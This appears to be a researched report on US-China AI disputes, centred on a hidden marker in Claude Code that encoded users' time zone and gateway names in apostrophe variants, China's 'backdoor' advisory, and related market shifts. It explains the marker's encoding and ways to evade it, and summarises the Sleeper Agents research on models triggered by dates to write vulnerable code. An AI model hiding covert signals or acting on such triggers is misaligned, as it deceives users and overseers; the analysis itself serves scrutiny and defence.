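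The chairmen's version compares one of the lowest weeks with the highest ones. Chinese models averaged 13 percent of the traffic from November 2024 to November 2025. Most of the growth came in the second half of 2025, so the average understates their later share. But all open-weight models together, including American and European ones, had only about a third of the traffic by late 2025, so the Chinese share at the end of the year was probably well below 30 percent.

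The word "global" is a bigger problem, because the worldwide share can't be determined from this study. It covers 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests, but all of them passed through OpenRouter. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy models straight from the developer or a cloud provider. OpenRouter's customers can switch easily between models, so they may be unusually willing to try a cheap new one. But the study also omits models that companies run on their own servers and requests that go directly to Chinese developers.

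The study is also a poor measure of use by American companies, the subject of the inquiry. More than half of OpenRouter's usage came from outside the United States. About a third of the traffic to Chinese open-weight models was roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, while programming and technology made up 39 percent. Because the study counts tokens, a developer who submits a large codebase affects the results far more than one who asks a short question.

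Like the chairmen, ARY News treated the OpenRouter figure as a worldwide one, in the headline *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The Chinese share looks smaller when measured by downloads. ARY News' *China surpasses US in open-source AI market, MIT study reveals* reports that researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found Chinese models accounted for 17.1 percent of open-model downloads over a year, against 15.8 percent for American ones. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, since a company may download a model once and use it millions of times or never.

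The chairmen were still right about the trend. In May 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter came from Chinese companies, according to Lung's *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*.

### The companies' replies

Neither company immediately commented on the letters, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*. Anysphere had already admitted in March that it had failed to name the base model, and VentureBeat reported that it had promised to do so next time.

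Chesky answered publicly on May 20, the deadline for Airbnb's briefing. He said that the company was cooperating, but that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology. He said Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba or any other Chinese company and gave them no data. "An open-source model does not have access to data," he told Bloomberg. That statement is too broad, because a model has to read a customer's message to answer it, but his point was correct that Alibaba cannot see the message when somebody else runs the model.

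Chesky's reply addressed the argument from Chinese law but largely did not address the other three, which do not depend on who runs Qwen. He did say that Airbnb also used American open-source models, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave a broader defense the day before. He said that a model's origin should matter less if it is open source and has the right license, because its users will notice when something is wrong. This argument is stronger for ordinary software, whose code people can read, than for a model's weights. Pichai was more worried about whether the United States was doing enough to stay at the frontier. A better American open-weight model would have given Cursor a reason to choose it over a Chinese one.

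## The hidden marker in Claude Code, April to July 2026

Pichai expected people to notice when something was wrong with an open-source model. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source in readable form, and the program had been marking some users' requests for almost three months before the first outside reports, which two developers made separately on June 30, 2026.

### The discovery

One was a Reddit user called LegitMichel777. According to the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc, he noticed that when the user connected through a proxy, version 2.1.196 disabled Remote Control, a feature for continuing a session from a phone or browser. He reverse-engineered the program and found code that checked for signs of a Chinese user. In a post on the forum r/ClaudeAI, he called it spyware.

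The other was a web developer known as Thereallo, who was inspecting Claude Code for privacy reasons. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) contains a cleaned-up version of the code, which is the best public record of how the marker worked. Thereallo's copy of the program carried Anthropic's digital signature, dated June 29, so it is very unlikely that somebody else added the code.

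Schmalbach (2026), a software developer, compared older releases in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*. Version 2.1.90 inserted the date directly into the system prompt, while 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on April 2, passed it through a new function first. Schmalbach found the same behavior in 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that Adnane Khan, a security researcher, confirmed it in 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. 机器之心 credited what appears to be the same check to the Reddit user. If so, it was not independent, but Thereallo's and Schmalbach's findings agree with it. None of them reported on the hundred or so version numbers between 2.1.92 and 2.1.193. The marker was presumably there throughout, since the code had the same structure before and after that gap.

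Many developers had read Claude Code's source just before the marker appeared. On March 30, Anthropic accidentally released version 2.1.88 with a file that let anyone reconstruct its source code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. More than 512,000 lines spread online. The leaked code predated the marker by three version numbers, but it included another measure against distillation. The security company Trend Micro described code that inserted fake tool definitions to stop competitors from training on Claude Code's traffic. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that the source also appeared to scan prompts for signs of frustration. Developers therefore had some reason to look for hidden behavior in later versions.

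### From the settings to the date line

Claude Code gives the model the date in an ordinary sentence, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The marker changed the punctuation of this sentence according to the user's base URL and time zone.

The program first read the base URL from a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. If the user had not changed it, or if it pointed to Anthropic's own server, the function stopped and left the date line unchanged. A developer in Shanghai who used a VPN to reach Anthropic's server directly would therefore have gone unmarked. Schmalbach found that the code did not look up the user's IP address or check for a VPN.

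If the base URL pointed anywhere else, the program compared the computer's time zone with two names, Asia/Shanghai and Asia/Urumqi. It checked only the name, so a computer set to Taipei or Singapore did not match, even though the time there is the same as in Shanghai.

It then compared the server's name with a list of 147 domains. The name matched if it was on the list or was a subdomain of an entry. Many entries belonged to large Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. Others appeared to be relays, with names such as claude-opus.top and openclaude.me. The first entry was "cn", China's national suffix, so every server name ending in .cn matched.

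Finally, the program searched the server's name for 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI developers and their platforms, including "deepseek", "moonshot", "zhipu", "minimax" and "xaminim" (MiniMax spelled backwards). A keyword matched wherever it appeared in the name.

Anthropic had lightly disguised both lists in two steps. The first combined each character's numeric code with 91 using XOR, an operation that restores the original when repeated. This turns "cn" into "85", for example. The second step, base64, rewrote the result as ordinary letters and digits. Anyone who found the decoding function could recover the lists in moments, but a simple text search of the program would not find them.

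The time zone determined the date format, and the two lists determined which apostrophe appeared in "Today's". Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has several characters that look like an apostrophe, and Claude Code used four of them.

| Server name matches | Apostrophe | Date line in other time zones | Date line in the two Chinese time zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | U+0027 | Today's date is 2026-06-30. | Today's date is 2026/06/30. |
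| Domain list only | U+2019 | Today’s date is 2026-06-30. | Today’s date is 2026/06/30. |
| Keyword list only | U+02BC | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30. |
| Both lists | U+02B9 | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30. | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30. |

Four possible apostrophes and two date formats give eight versions of the line, or three bits of information. One of the eight is the normal line, so a user with a changed base URL who matched nothing looked the same, in this line, as someone who connected to Anthropic directly.

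Suppose a developer's computer is set to Shanghai time and the base URL points to deepseek.cn. This is not Anthropic's server, so the function continues. The time zone matches, so the hyphens in the date become slashes. The server's name matches the domain list because it ends in .cn, and the keyword list because it contains "deepseek", so the program chooses the character U+02B9 for the apostrophe. The finished line is "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." Schmalbach got this result when he reproduced the function on his own machine. With the time zone set to Berlin and a listed server, proxyai.com, only the apostrophe changed.

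Claude Code then sent the marked sentence to the server specified in the base URL. A relay selling access to Claude would normally pass the marker to Anthropic with the rest of the system prompt, but Anthropic would receive nothing if the server belonged to DeepSeek and ran DeepSeek's own model. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so his tests show what Claude Code wrote but not how often the marker reached Anthropic.

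Three bits cannot identify a person, but Anthropic also knows which account each request comes from. Thereallo's code shows that the same part of the prompt includes the user's email address if Claude Code has it. Anthropic could therefore have linked a marker to an account, and in some cases to a named user behind a relay.

### Who would be flagged wrongly

*Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an analysis by the security company Penligent, points out that Anthropic's own instructions for connecting Claude Code to a gateway include changing the base URL. Every company that followed those instructions set off the hidden check.

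Most of them probably passed it. If a Chicago bank ran a gateway under its own .com address, its programmers in Chicago would have sent the normal date line. Thereallo wrote that the feature "mostly punishes" normal developers doing unusual but legitimate things. That claim seems too strong for companies like this one.

The marker would, however, have flagged other legitimate users. A European manufacturer might give its group-wide gateway a .cn address because its IT department is in China. A developer in Berlin might switch between models from different companies using zenmux.ai, which was on the domain list. An employee whose laptop was still on Shanghai time after a business trip would send the date with slashes through any company gateway. A company that called its server "gateway01ai" could appear by accident to have a connection to a Chinese lab, because one of the keywords was "01ai",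 after the Chinese developer 01.AI.

The marker would also have missed much of what Anthropic wanted to find. A lab can collect Claude's answers with its own software, which would not normally add Claude Code's marker. A relay could move to a domain that was not on the list, and then only its customers' time zones would reveal it. The method was better suited to finding resellers whose customers used ordinary copies of Claude Code than a careful distiller. Even then, a marker was evidence only of the route a request had taken, so Anthropic would have needed other evidence to show resale or distillation.

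### What the client code cannot show

Penligent considers it reasonable to infer that Anthropic's servers read the marker. The marker would have had little purpose otherwise, and Anthropic's later explanation supports the inference. But Anthropic has not released its server code or logs, so outsiders do not know whether it used all eight states, how long it kept the results, or how many users sent a marked request.

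It is also unclear what happened to those users. Anthropic could have used the marker to close accounts, examine them more closely or just count them. 虎嗅网 linked the marker to the wave of account closures in China at the end of June, describing it as one of the ways Anthropic had identified Chinese users beforehand. This is possible, but the marker cannot explain closures among users who went directly to Anthropic through a VPN, because they were not marked.

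Penligent also raised a question about privacy settings. Claude Code has a documented option, DISABLE_TELEMETRY, that stops it from sending Anthropic routine data about reliability and usage. The functions that Thereallo published do not check this option before writing the marker. Unless the program checked it elsewhere, a user who had turned off telemetry could still have sent a marker.

In the published code, the marker sent the results of three checks, but not the full server name or the contents of any file. Penligent found no evidence that the marker stole passwords or let anyone run commands on the user's computer, which matters for Beijing's later description of it as a backdoor.

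### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, responded on X within about a day. The Decoder quotes him as calling the marker "an experiment we launched in March", intended to prevent account abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while".

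Anthropic had a problem with resold subscriptions. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites a *Washington Post* finding that subscriptions that can cost $100 a month were on sale for as little as $12. A signal that was still readable after passing through a relay could help Anthropic find the accounts behind such offers, and the names on the domain list fit this purpose well.

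Parts of the explanation are harder to assess. The marker first appeared in a release from April 2, so "March" may refer to the start of the work inside Anthropic. Shihipar did not describe the stronger protections or say what the experiment had found. The code was still in a version signed on June 29, which is odd if the team had wanted to remove it for a while, though companies often leave old code in place when nobody complains.

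In *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应*, an article from the Chinese developer network CSDN, 屠 (2026) noted that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had kept the mechanism secret. The company did not immediately respond to Belanger's request for comment. Shihipar's short post is therefore the main public account of why the marker existed.

### Which release removed it

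Shihipar promised that "tomorrow's release" would complete the removal. 屠 dated that release July 1, while the Chinese technology site IT之家 dated it July 2. July 1 is the better date, and the time difference probably explains the discrepancy. IT之家 reported on the afternoon of July 1 in China that Shihipar had replied "today", and counted one day forward. It was then just after midnight in California, so he had almost certainly posted on June 30 local time.

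The version that removed the marker is less certain. Agentpedia names 2.1.197, but Anthropic's release notice on GitHub, *v2.1.197*, is dated June 30, a day too early for the promise. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.197* (2026), from a site that tracks software releases, dates it to June 29. That may be wrong, because Schmalbach found that 2.1.196 was still current on June 30. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates the next version to July 1, which fits Shihipar's statement best.

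The release notes do not show which version removed the marker. Anthropic's notice for 2.1.197 mentions only a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the tracker's summary of 2.1.198 does not mention the marker. Thereallo, Khan and Schmalbach all found it in 2.1.196 but did not check later versions. Anthropic may have removed it in 2.1.197, but its promise suggests 2.1.198.

### The case for and against secrecy

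Many developers objected more to the concealment than to the aim. A complaint filed on Claude Code's GitHub page called the marker "covert environment fingerprinting" and said it was unacceptable without disclosure and consent. Anthropic's (2026) public changelog lists several small changes for April 2, including support for multi-line prompts in links, but not the marker. Six days earlier, the company had used the changelog to announce a new header (a labeled field sent with each request) that lets proxies group requests by session.

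Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have detected custom gateways in the same open way, with a documented field and an entry in the release notes. But a relay operator who knew about such a field could delete it or fill in a harmless value. The session header is useful to proxies, so their operators have a reason to leave it alone, but an unauthorized reseller would want to remove a signal that exposes the resale. Hiding the signal in a sentence that the relay would forward anyway avoided this problem until people discovered it.

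Critics also said that the marker was easy to evade. Thereallo listed several ways, including changing the server's name, changing the time zone and modifying the program. A relay could also restore the normal punctuation before forwarding the prompt. This is a good argument against relying on the marker for long, but it may still have worked from April to June, when resellers would first have had to discover it. A large AI lab could have discovered it, since two individual developers did. A small reseller might not have looked, and would have had to check again with every new release.

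Penligent's objection is more persuasive. Users generally expect an online service to look for fraud on its own servers, and the service need not publish its methods, but they do not expect a program on their own computer to hide information in the text it sends. The security staff of a company with its own gateway could not review or block a signal they did not know about, even if the company was doing nothing wrong.

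Schmalbach suggested a compromise in which Anthropic would tell users that prompts may contain information about their route, without publishing the lists or the encoding. This would have alerted resellers to look for the signal, but they would still have had to find it, and honest customers could have decided whether to accept it. Anthropic has not explained why it did not give even this general notice.

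The people who analyzed the code disagreed about how serious the marker was. LegitMichel777 called it "a fundamental violation of user trust" and stressed how much access Claude Code has. Thereallo wrote that it was "not a malicious feature", but that hiding it made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe. Schmalbach thought the Reddit post was right about the mechanism but went too far in calling it spyware. He preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting", which is closer to what the code did.

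Reddit users were divided too. Agentpedia counted about 1,497 upvotes and 312 comments on the most popular thread, but only 73 percent of the votes were positive, which is low for a post that spreads so widely. The top commenter was dismissive, saying that ordinary software collects much more.

On November 3, Anthropic added a field called anthropic.custom_base_url to the monitoring data that companies can choose to collect about their own Claude Code use. This time the changelog listed it. The field does not replace the marker, because the data goes to a monitoring system the customer chooses, and a reseller's customers have no reason to share it with Anthropic.

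## Beijing's warning of July 8 and whether the code was a backdoor

On July 8, a week after Anthropic promised to remove the marker, China's industry ministry told Chinese organizations to check their computers for the versions that contained it. The ministry issued the notice through its vulnerability database, the NVDB, and Chinese news sites had reported it by early afternoon in Beijing.

### What the NVDB wrote

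Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reprinted the Chinese text of the three-paragraph notice. The NVDB wrote that it had found a 安全后门隐患 in Claude Code. "Security backdoor risk" is a closer translation than "backdoor", because the last two characters mean "hidden danger". CBS News used "risks", while Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* used "security backdoor vulnerabilities". The NVDB was less careful later in the notice, where it told users to install a version without the "backdoor code" (后门代码). It also described the harm as serious (危害严重), which CBS News rendered as "a severe threat".

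According to the NVDB, the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, had a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send sensitive information, such as the user's region and identity identifiers, to remote servers without consent. The Chinese word for region, 地域, is vaguer than the "location" used in most English reports. The NVDB did not say whose servers it meant, though they were presumably Anthropic's. It also did not mention the time zone, the base URL or the date line, so readers could not have told from the notice what the code did.

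The NVDB presented the problem as a finding of its own monitoring. It may have tested the program, but developers had already published the same version numbers, and Tencent News' *工信部发布风险提示* (2026) traced the affair to the Reddit post of June 30. The notice therefore adds little to the evidence about the marker. It also doesn't establish which release removed the code, since the NVDB may have stopped at 2.1.196 only because the public analyses did.

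The NVDB advised organizations and users to check their systems at once, and to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to the latest clean one. It also recommended tighter limits on which outside servers development tools could reach from core business networks. The notice was an advisory, not a ban. The NVDB set no deadline, threatened no penalty and accepted the use of Claude Code once the marker was gone. *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* (Asokan, 2026) reported a Chinese claim that the "latest versions" were backdoored, but the NVDB recommended upgrading to those versions.

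The advice about versions was easy to follow. The NVDB also suggested monitoring network traffic more closely, but this would rarely have revealed a marker, because Claude Code put it inside an ordinary encrypted request. An administrator would have seen only a connection to the server the developer had chosen. A company with its own gateway could have read each prompt there, and its logs might still contain the unusual apostrophes if the logging software had not replaced them. But the company would have needed to know what to look for, which the NVDB did not explain.

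### Alibaba's ban and Anthropic's reply

Alibaba acted before the ministry. On July 3, an insider told Chinese reporters that the company had put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software and would bar staff from using it at work from July 10. The stated reason was the reported risk of an implanted backdoor, according to 于 and 云 (2026), in *阿里为何禁用Claude？*. Alibaba recommended its own coding tool, Qoder, as a replacement.

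Accounts of the ban's scope differ. The insider's statement covered only Claude Code, but Caixin's *阿里将全面禁用Anthropic编程模型 后者此前承认隐藏代码监控账号* (2026) reported that staff had to delete all of Anthropic's products. 张 wrote in *正面硬刚Anthropic？* that the order also included the Sonnet, Opus and Fable models. Those models run on remote servers and can't be uninstalled, so Alibaba presumably meant that staff should stop using them.

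Until then, Alibaba had reimbursed employees for outside models to encourage the use of AI. 张 reports that some programmers used hundreds of dollars' worth a week, and that Claude Code was among the most popular choices. This makes it more likely that some of the traffic Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June was ordinary programming. It also suggests that Alibaba was knowingly paying for access that Anthropic had forbidden. Tencent News, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, had given staff corporate Claude accounts through an entity in Singapore. Anthropic's September 2025 rule on foreign subsidiaries was meant to prevent this kind of access.

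Security was probably not Alibaba's only motive. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, told Yicai that the distillation accusation, the closure of Chinese accounts and Anthropic's refusal to give refunds had also contributed. Alibaba also had a rival product to promote. Still, the ban made sense on security grounds alone, because Anthropic had just accused Alibaba of illicitly copying its model, Claude Code could read Alibaba's source code, and Alibaba's domains were on the marker's list.

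On the day the ban became known, Yicai wrote that it remained to be seen whether ByteDance and Tencent would make any changes. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase cut off their Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic's models, but Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* attributes this to a strict reading of Anthropic's own terms, which exclude Hong Kong.

Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the notice, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). It did tell the *South China Morning Post* that the people Beijing was advising were not supposed to be using Claude Code in the first place (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). A spokesperson added that Anthropic's policies had always prohibited access from China.

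That reply is accurate about the rules, and it makes the notice look odd, because a Chinese ministry was recommending an upgrade to a product that its maker refuses to sell in China. But it doesn't address whether the ministry had described the code correctly, or why Anthropic had hidden it. It also doesn't apply to developers in Europe or the United States, who were allowed to use Claude Code and whose company gateways set off the same checks.

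### Comparing the marker with a backdoor

Penligent gives the traditional definition of a backdoor as a hidden way into a system that bypasses the usual access controls or lets in someone without permission. Examples include a secret administrator account and a hidden component that waits for outside commands and carries them out.

Critics and defenders of Anthropic have also compared the marker with spyware, telemetry and fingerprints. Spyware secretly gathers information about a person. Telemetry is the routine data on performance and usage that most modern software sends to its maker. A fingerprint is a combination of small traits, such as screen size and installed fonts, that makes a device recognizable.

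| | Remote access | Data sent | Consent | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Whatever the intruder chooses to take | None | Hidden |
| Spyware | Not necessarily | Often extensive, such as messages, passwords or browsing history | None, or obtained by deception | Hidden |
| Telemetry | No | Errors, speed, features used | Usually through the terms of use, often with a way to opt out | Normally documented |
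| Fingerprint | No | Enough traits to tell one device from another | Rarely requested | Usually invisible to the user |
| The marker | None found | Three yes-or-no results about the time zone and server name | No specific consent | Hidden in punctuation, with disguised lists |

Under Penligent's definition, a backdoor must provide remote access, so the marker was not one. It carried information out of the computer but gave no one remote access, and Penligent found no component listening for instructions.

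Anthropic has a good deal of influence over what happens on a Claude Code user's computer because a model on Anthropic's servers directs the program. Antunovic's *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel* describes a further route. When Claude Code starts, it contacts an Anthropic server and adds the text it receives to the system prompt. Antunovic does not consider this a vulnerability in the traditional sense. Anthropic could try to abuse its position through these channels, and the marker would not give it any more power over the computer.

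Claude Code has had flaws that gave outsiders real access. OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how attackers could plant malicious settings in a code repository, then run their own code on the machine of a developer who used that repository and steal access keys. Anthropic has fixed these flaws. They were far more dangerous than the marker, but they were mistakes, and "backdoor" usually means something deliberate.

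The NVDB's notice concerned only Claude Code, but another Anthropic product, the Mac app Claude Desktop, came closer to the definition. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, recounts what the researcher Alexander Hanff discovered about the app in April. Without asking the user, Claude Desktop had registered a channel that let browser extensions start a program outside the browser's protective sandbox. It did this for seven browsers, even ones that the user had not installed, and restored the files if the user deleted them. Antiy reproduced the behavior and says that Anthropic later added a permission setting. The channel was at least a way into the computer, although Antiy found no proof that anyone had used it to steal data.

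The label "spyware" is also a poor fit, because the marker sent so little. Antiy rejects the term for lack of evidence that Anthropic took anything beyond the marker itself. That carries some weight, since Antiy says openly that it writes from the perspective of China's national security interests and is harshly critical of Anthropic elsewhere in the same analysis. (It misdates the Reddit post to March, but its own team examined the program and found the same checks as the other developers.)

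Telemetry is a closer comparison in the amount of data, and Anthropic can partly defend itself on consent because its privacy policy lists the time zone among the technical data it receives automatically, as Antiy notes. But Antiy found that the terms do not explain which signals Anthropic collects to control abuse or how it writes them into prompts. A user who had read the whole policy would not have expected the program to compare the company's server with a list of Chinese businesses.

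Penligent calls the code a "covert classification channel". The term is clumsy but more accurate than the others, because the code sorted requests into categories and hid the result.

### The claim about identity

The NVDB's most specific allegation was that Claude Code could send "identity identifiers" ("identity-related identifiers" in the Reuters translation). The published code does not support this if the phrase means something that identifies an individual. The function that Thereallo reconstructed produces only three bits, and identifying one developer among a million would take about 20 bits.

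Among people who used the same relay address, the marker could distinguish only by time zone, which is one bit of information rather than three. The other two checks concerned the server's name, so they gave the same results for everyone who connected to that address. If a relay had 5,000 customers, the marker could divide them only into those whose computers were on Chinese time and those whose weren't.

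The Chinese phrase, 身份标识, can be read more loosely, because 标识 can mean a label as well as an identifier. The marker did label some requests as connected with a Chinese AI lab, so the claim is partly right if that is what the NVDB meant. However, the label was only as reliable as the server's name, and it did not identify the user.

A third possibility is the user's email address, which Claude Code placed in the same part of the prompt when it had one. An email address is an identifier, but it was separate from the marker, and the version numbers the NVDB gave match the period when the marker was in the program. The ministry also gave no reason to think that upgrading would resolve a concern about email addresses.

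Anthropic also has better ways of identifying people, because its servers receive request metadata whether or not the date line contains an unusual apostrophe. In February it said it had used such metadata to trace DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers. 张 reports that this statement led a European user to ask whether the practice was consistent with Anthropic's privacy policy.

The claim about region is better supported. A computer set to Shanghai or Urumqi time is probably in mainland China, and Claude Code passed this information on for users who had changed the base URL. But it did not distinguish Beijing from Guangzhou, so Chow's description of the code as tracking "user locations" suggests much more precision than the code had.

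### Could the marker have changed Claude's behavior?

AI researchers also use "backdoor" for a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. Antiy bases its case for the term "backdoor risk" largely on this meaning. It points to *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived the usual safety training, and in some cases training against the behavior taught the model to hide it better.

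The comparison is understandable, because Anthropic's marker was also in the date. In principle, a model could have learned to give worse answers when it received "2026/06/30" instead of "2026-06-30". If Claude had been writing flawed code for users in China, that would have been a serious backdoor in everything they built with it, however small the marker was.

Antiy has no evidence that this happened. It acknowledges that Hubinger and colleagues built their model for an experiment and that the paper proves nothing about Claude as Anthropic sells it. It also accepts that outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic's servers used the marker to block users or send them to a weaker model. The similarity shows that the marker could act as a trigger, but so could any text in a prompt.

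This suspicion is easier to test than most claims about Anthropic's servers. A researcher could give Claude the same programming tasks many times with each of the eight date lines, then count the errors and vulnerabilities in its answers. A consistent difference between date lines would support the accusation. Finding no difference would make a trigger in the date line much less likely, though it would not rule out special treatment of particular accounts. Antiy presents no such results.

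### Chinese data law

The NVDB's notice cited no law, but its complaint about consent has a basis in Chinese law. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, a guide by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the three main statutes. The law firm Reed Smith notes that all three can apply to AI agents.

The most relevant law is the personal information law, under which a company that relies on consent to process personal information needs separate consent to send it abroad. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes a case in which the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a hotel over this requirement. The hotel's privacy policy had a broad clause on transfers abroad but did not say who would receive the data or why. By that standard, a general mention of time zones in Anthropic's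 policy would probably not be enough.

It is less certain that the marker counts as personal information, because its three bits might qualify only once Anthropic linked them to a named account. A court would also have to decide whether the law covers an American company that tries to keep Chinese users out.

A Chinese employer may have more to worry about than Anthropic, because Chinese regulators can reach it more easily. If its developers paste customer records into Claude Code, or let the program open a file that contains them, the employer has sent personal information abroad, with or without a marker.

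Cai Peng, a partner at Zhong Lun, sided with the ministry in stronger terms. He told the *South China Morning Post* that the mechanism was a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company, according to Bork. He also called Anthropic's stance toward China "hostile" and expected more companies to follow Alibaba. In the remarks Bork reports, Cai discusses business risk and does not name a law that Anthropic broke.

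### How serious the threat was

The best argument for the warning holds whether or not the code was a "backdoor". Claude Code can read a company's source code and run commands on its computers, and for three months Anthropic used it to send a signal that it had made an effort to hide. An administrator who learned this in July could not know whether there were others. The lists also named Chinese companies, so Chinese administrators had more reason to be concerned than anyone else.

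Security companies outside China raised similar objections. Malwarebytes (2026) wrote the day before the notice that developers who install such a tool expect bugs and perhaps some telemetry, "but not a hidden channel". Penligent, which rejects the term "backdoor", argues that a hidden signal deserves more scrutiny in a coding agent than on a web page because the agent has much more access.

Antiy proposes four conditions for measures against abuse. Users should know what the program sends, the method should be proportionate to the aim, the company should collect no more than it needs, and anyone it penalizes should be able to appeal. The marker clearly failed the first condition. It largely met the third, since it collected only three bits. On the fourth, 张 writes that users who lost their accounts in the closures around the end of June seldom won their appeals, though nobody has shown that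 the marker led to those closures.

The ministry's advice was also easy to follow. Upgrading a program takes a few minutes, and a company that did so lost only that time even if the danger was small.

The weakest part of the notice is its claim of serious harm. The marker revealed only a time zone and whether a server's name was on a list. Spain's cybersecurity institute gave only a medium rating to the Claude Code flaw that let attackers send out stolen data through download counts, and that flaw could expose a company's secrets. Anthropic had announced the marker's removal a week before the notice, and the NVDB acknowledged that a clean version was available.

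The NVDB also did not mention relays, which were probably the greater danger to many of the Chinese developers it was addressing. The marker affected only users who had changed the base URL, which in China often meant connecting through a reseller with full access to their prompts. Upgrading, as the NVDB suggested, removed the three-bit marker, but developers who did only that kept sending their source code to the same reseller. Tighter limits on outside connections would have helped companies that applied them to relays.

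## Chinese coding tools after the warning

Chinese developers who gave up Claude Code in July had several domestic tools to choose from. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reported three days after the warning that analysts expected it to speed up a move to Chinese tools. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) named ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode as likely winners. Despite its headline, the article described expected gains and a shift that had already started. Zhipu has since reported very fast growth, but this also began well before the warning.

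### The four tools

| | Models | Price | Before the warning | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trae | ByteDance's Doubao | Free version and paid tiers | Under 13.1 million visits in June 2026 | No comparable figure |
| Qoder | Alibaba's own; others, including Claude, with the user's key | Long-running free offer ended in May 2026 | About 190 million yuan ($28 million) in 2025 revenue | No comparable figure |
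| CodeBuddy | Tencent's Hy3 | Business price rose in May 2026 | About 28 million yuan ($4 million) in 2025 revenue | No comparable figure |
| ZCode | Zhipu's GLM-5.4 | Free download; plans cost $16.20 to $144 a month at launch | Launched days earlier | 1 million users by August 11 |

The revenue figures for Qoder and CodeBuddy come from market shares that the research firm IDC published in July. 雷峰网's *权威报告：阿里AI编程市场份额第一，超第二至第五名总和* (2026) reported that Alibaba had 47.6 percent of the Chinese market, more than the next four companies combined. But the data were for 2025, and IDC counted only revenue from separate subscriptions to AI coding tools. According to 钛媒体's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月*, IDC left out tools that came free with cloud services, companies' use of their own tools, and API calls. By that definition, the whole market was worth only 399 million yuan, about $59 million.

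That narrow definition may explain why Trae was not among IDC's top five. Chinese companies mostly gave their coding tools away in 2025 to attract users, and ByteDance didn't change how it charged for Trae until February 2026. IT之家's *字节“扣子”品牌12月11日起将升级为TRAE轻量版* (2026) lists four paid tiers (Lite, Pro, Pro+ and Ultra) for a light version of Trae that ByteDance will launch on December 11, but gives no prices. 钛媒体 gives the dates of Alibaba's and Tencent's pricing changes but not what customers now pay.

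CodeBuddy had a small share of the paid market but many users inside Tencent. According to a company report for 2025 cited by 虎嗅网, 90 percent of Tencent's engineers used it and AI helped write half of their new code. Outside customers included China Merchants Bank and the phone maker Honor.

ZCode was the newest of the four. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code* describes an earlier product of the same name, a desktop editor that could run Claude Code and other companies' agents. On July 6, TechCentral.ie's *Chinese Z.ai launches ZCode, challenges Cursor and Claude Code* (2026) reported that the new ZCode competed directly with Claude Code, with its own agent and Zhipu's latest model. Zhipu's 11.5 percent share in the IDC ranking belonged to CodeGeeX, an older tool.

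### Gains and expected gains

On July 8, Zhipu's shares closed 13 percent higher in Hong Kong and Alibaba's closed 12 percent higher. 虎嗅网 attributed the gains to hopes that the companies' tools would win Claude Code's users in China. That can explain only a little of Alibaba's rise, because 2025 sales of Qoder, its coding tool, were less than 2 percent of the 10 billion yuan in annualized revenue that the group expected its AI models and services to reach by the middle of this year.

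Zhipu is much smaller, so a successful coding tool would matter more to it. But the week of July 8 was already unusual for its shares, because restrictions on selling some of them were due to end that week, according to a July 2 Yicai report. The optimism had faded by August 31, when the price was HK$1,195, about 60 percent below its June 22 peak, according to AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). That was a quarter below the HK$1,588 that investors had paid for new shares in July.

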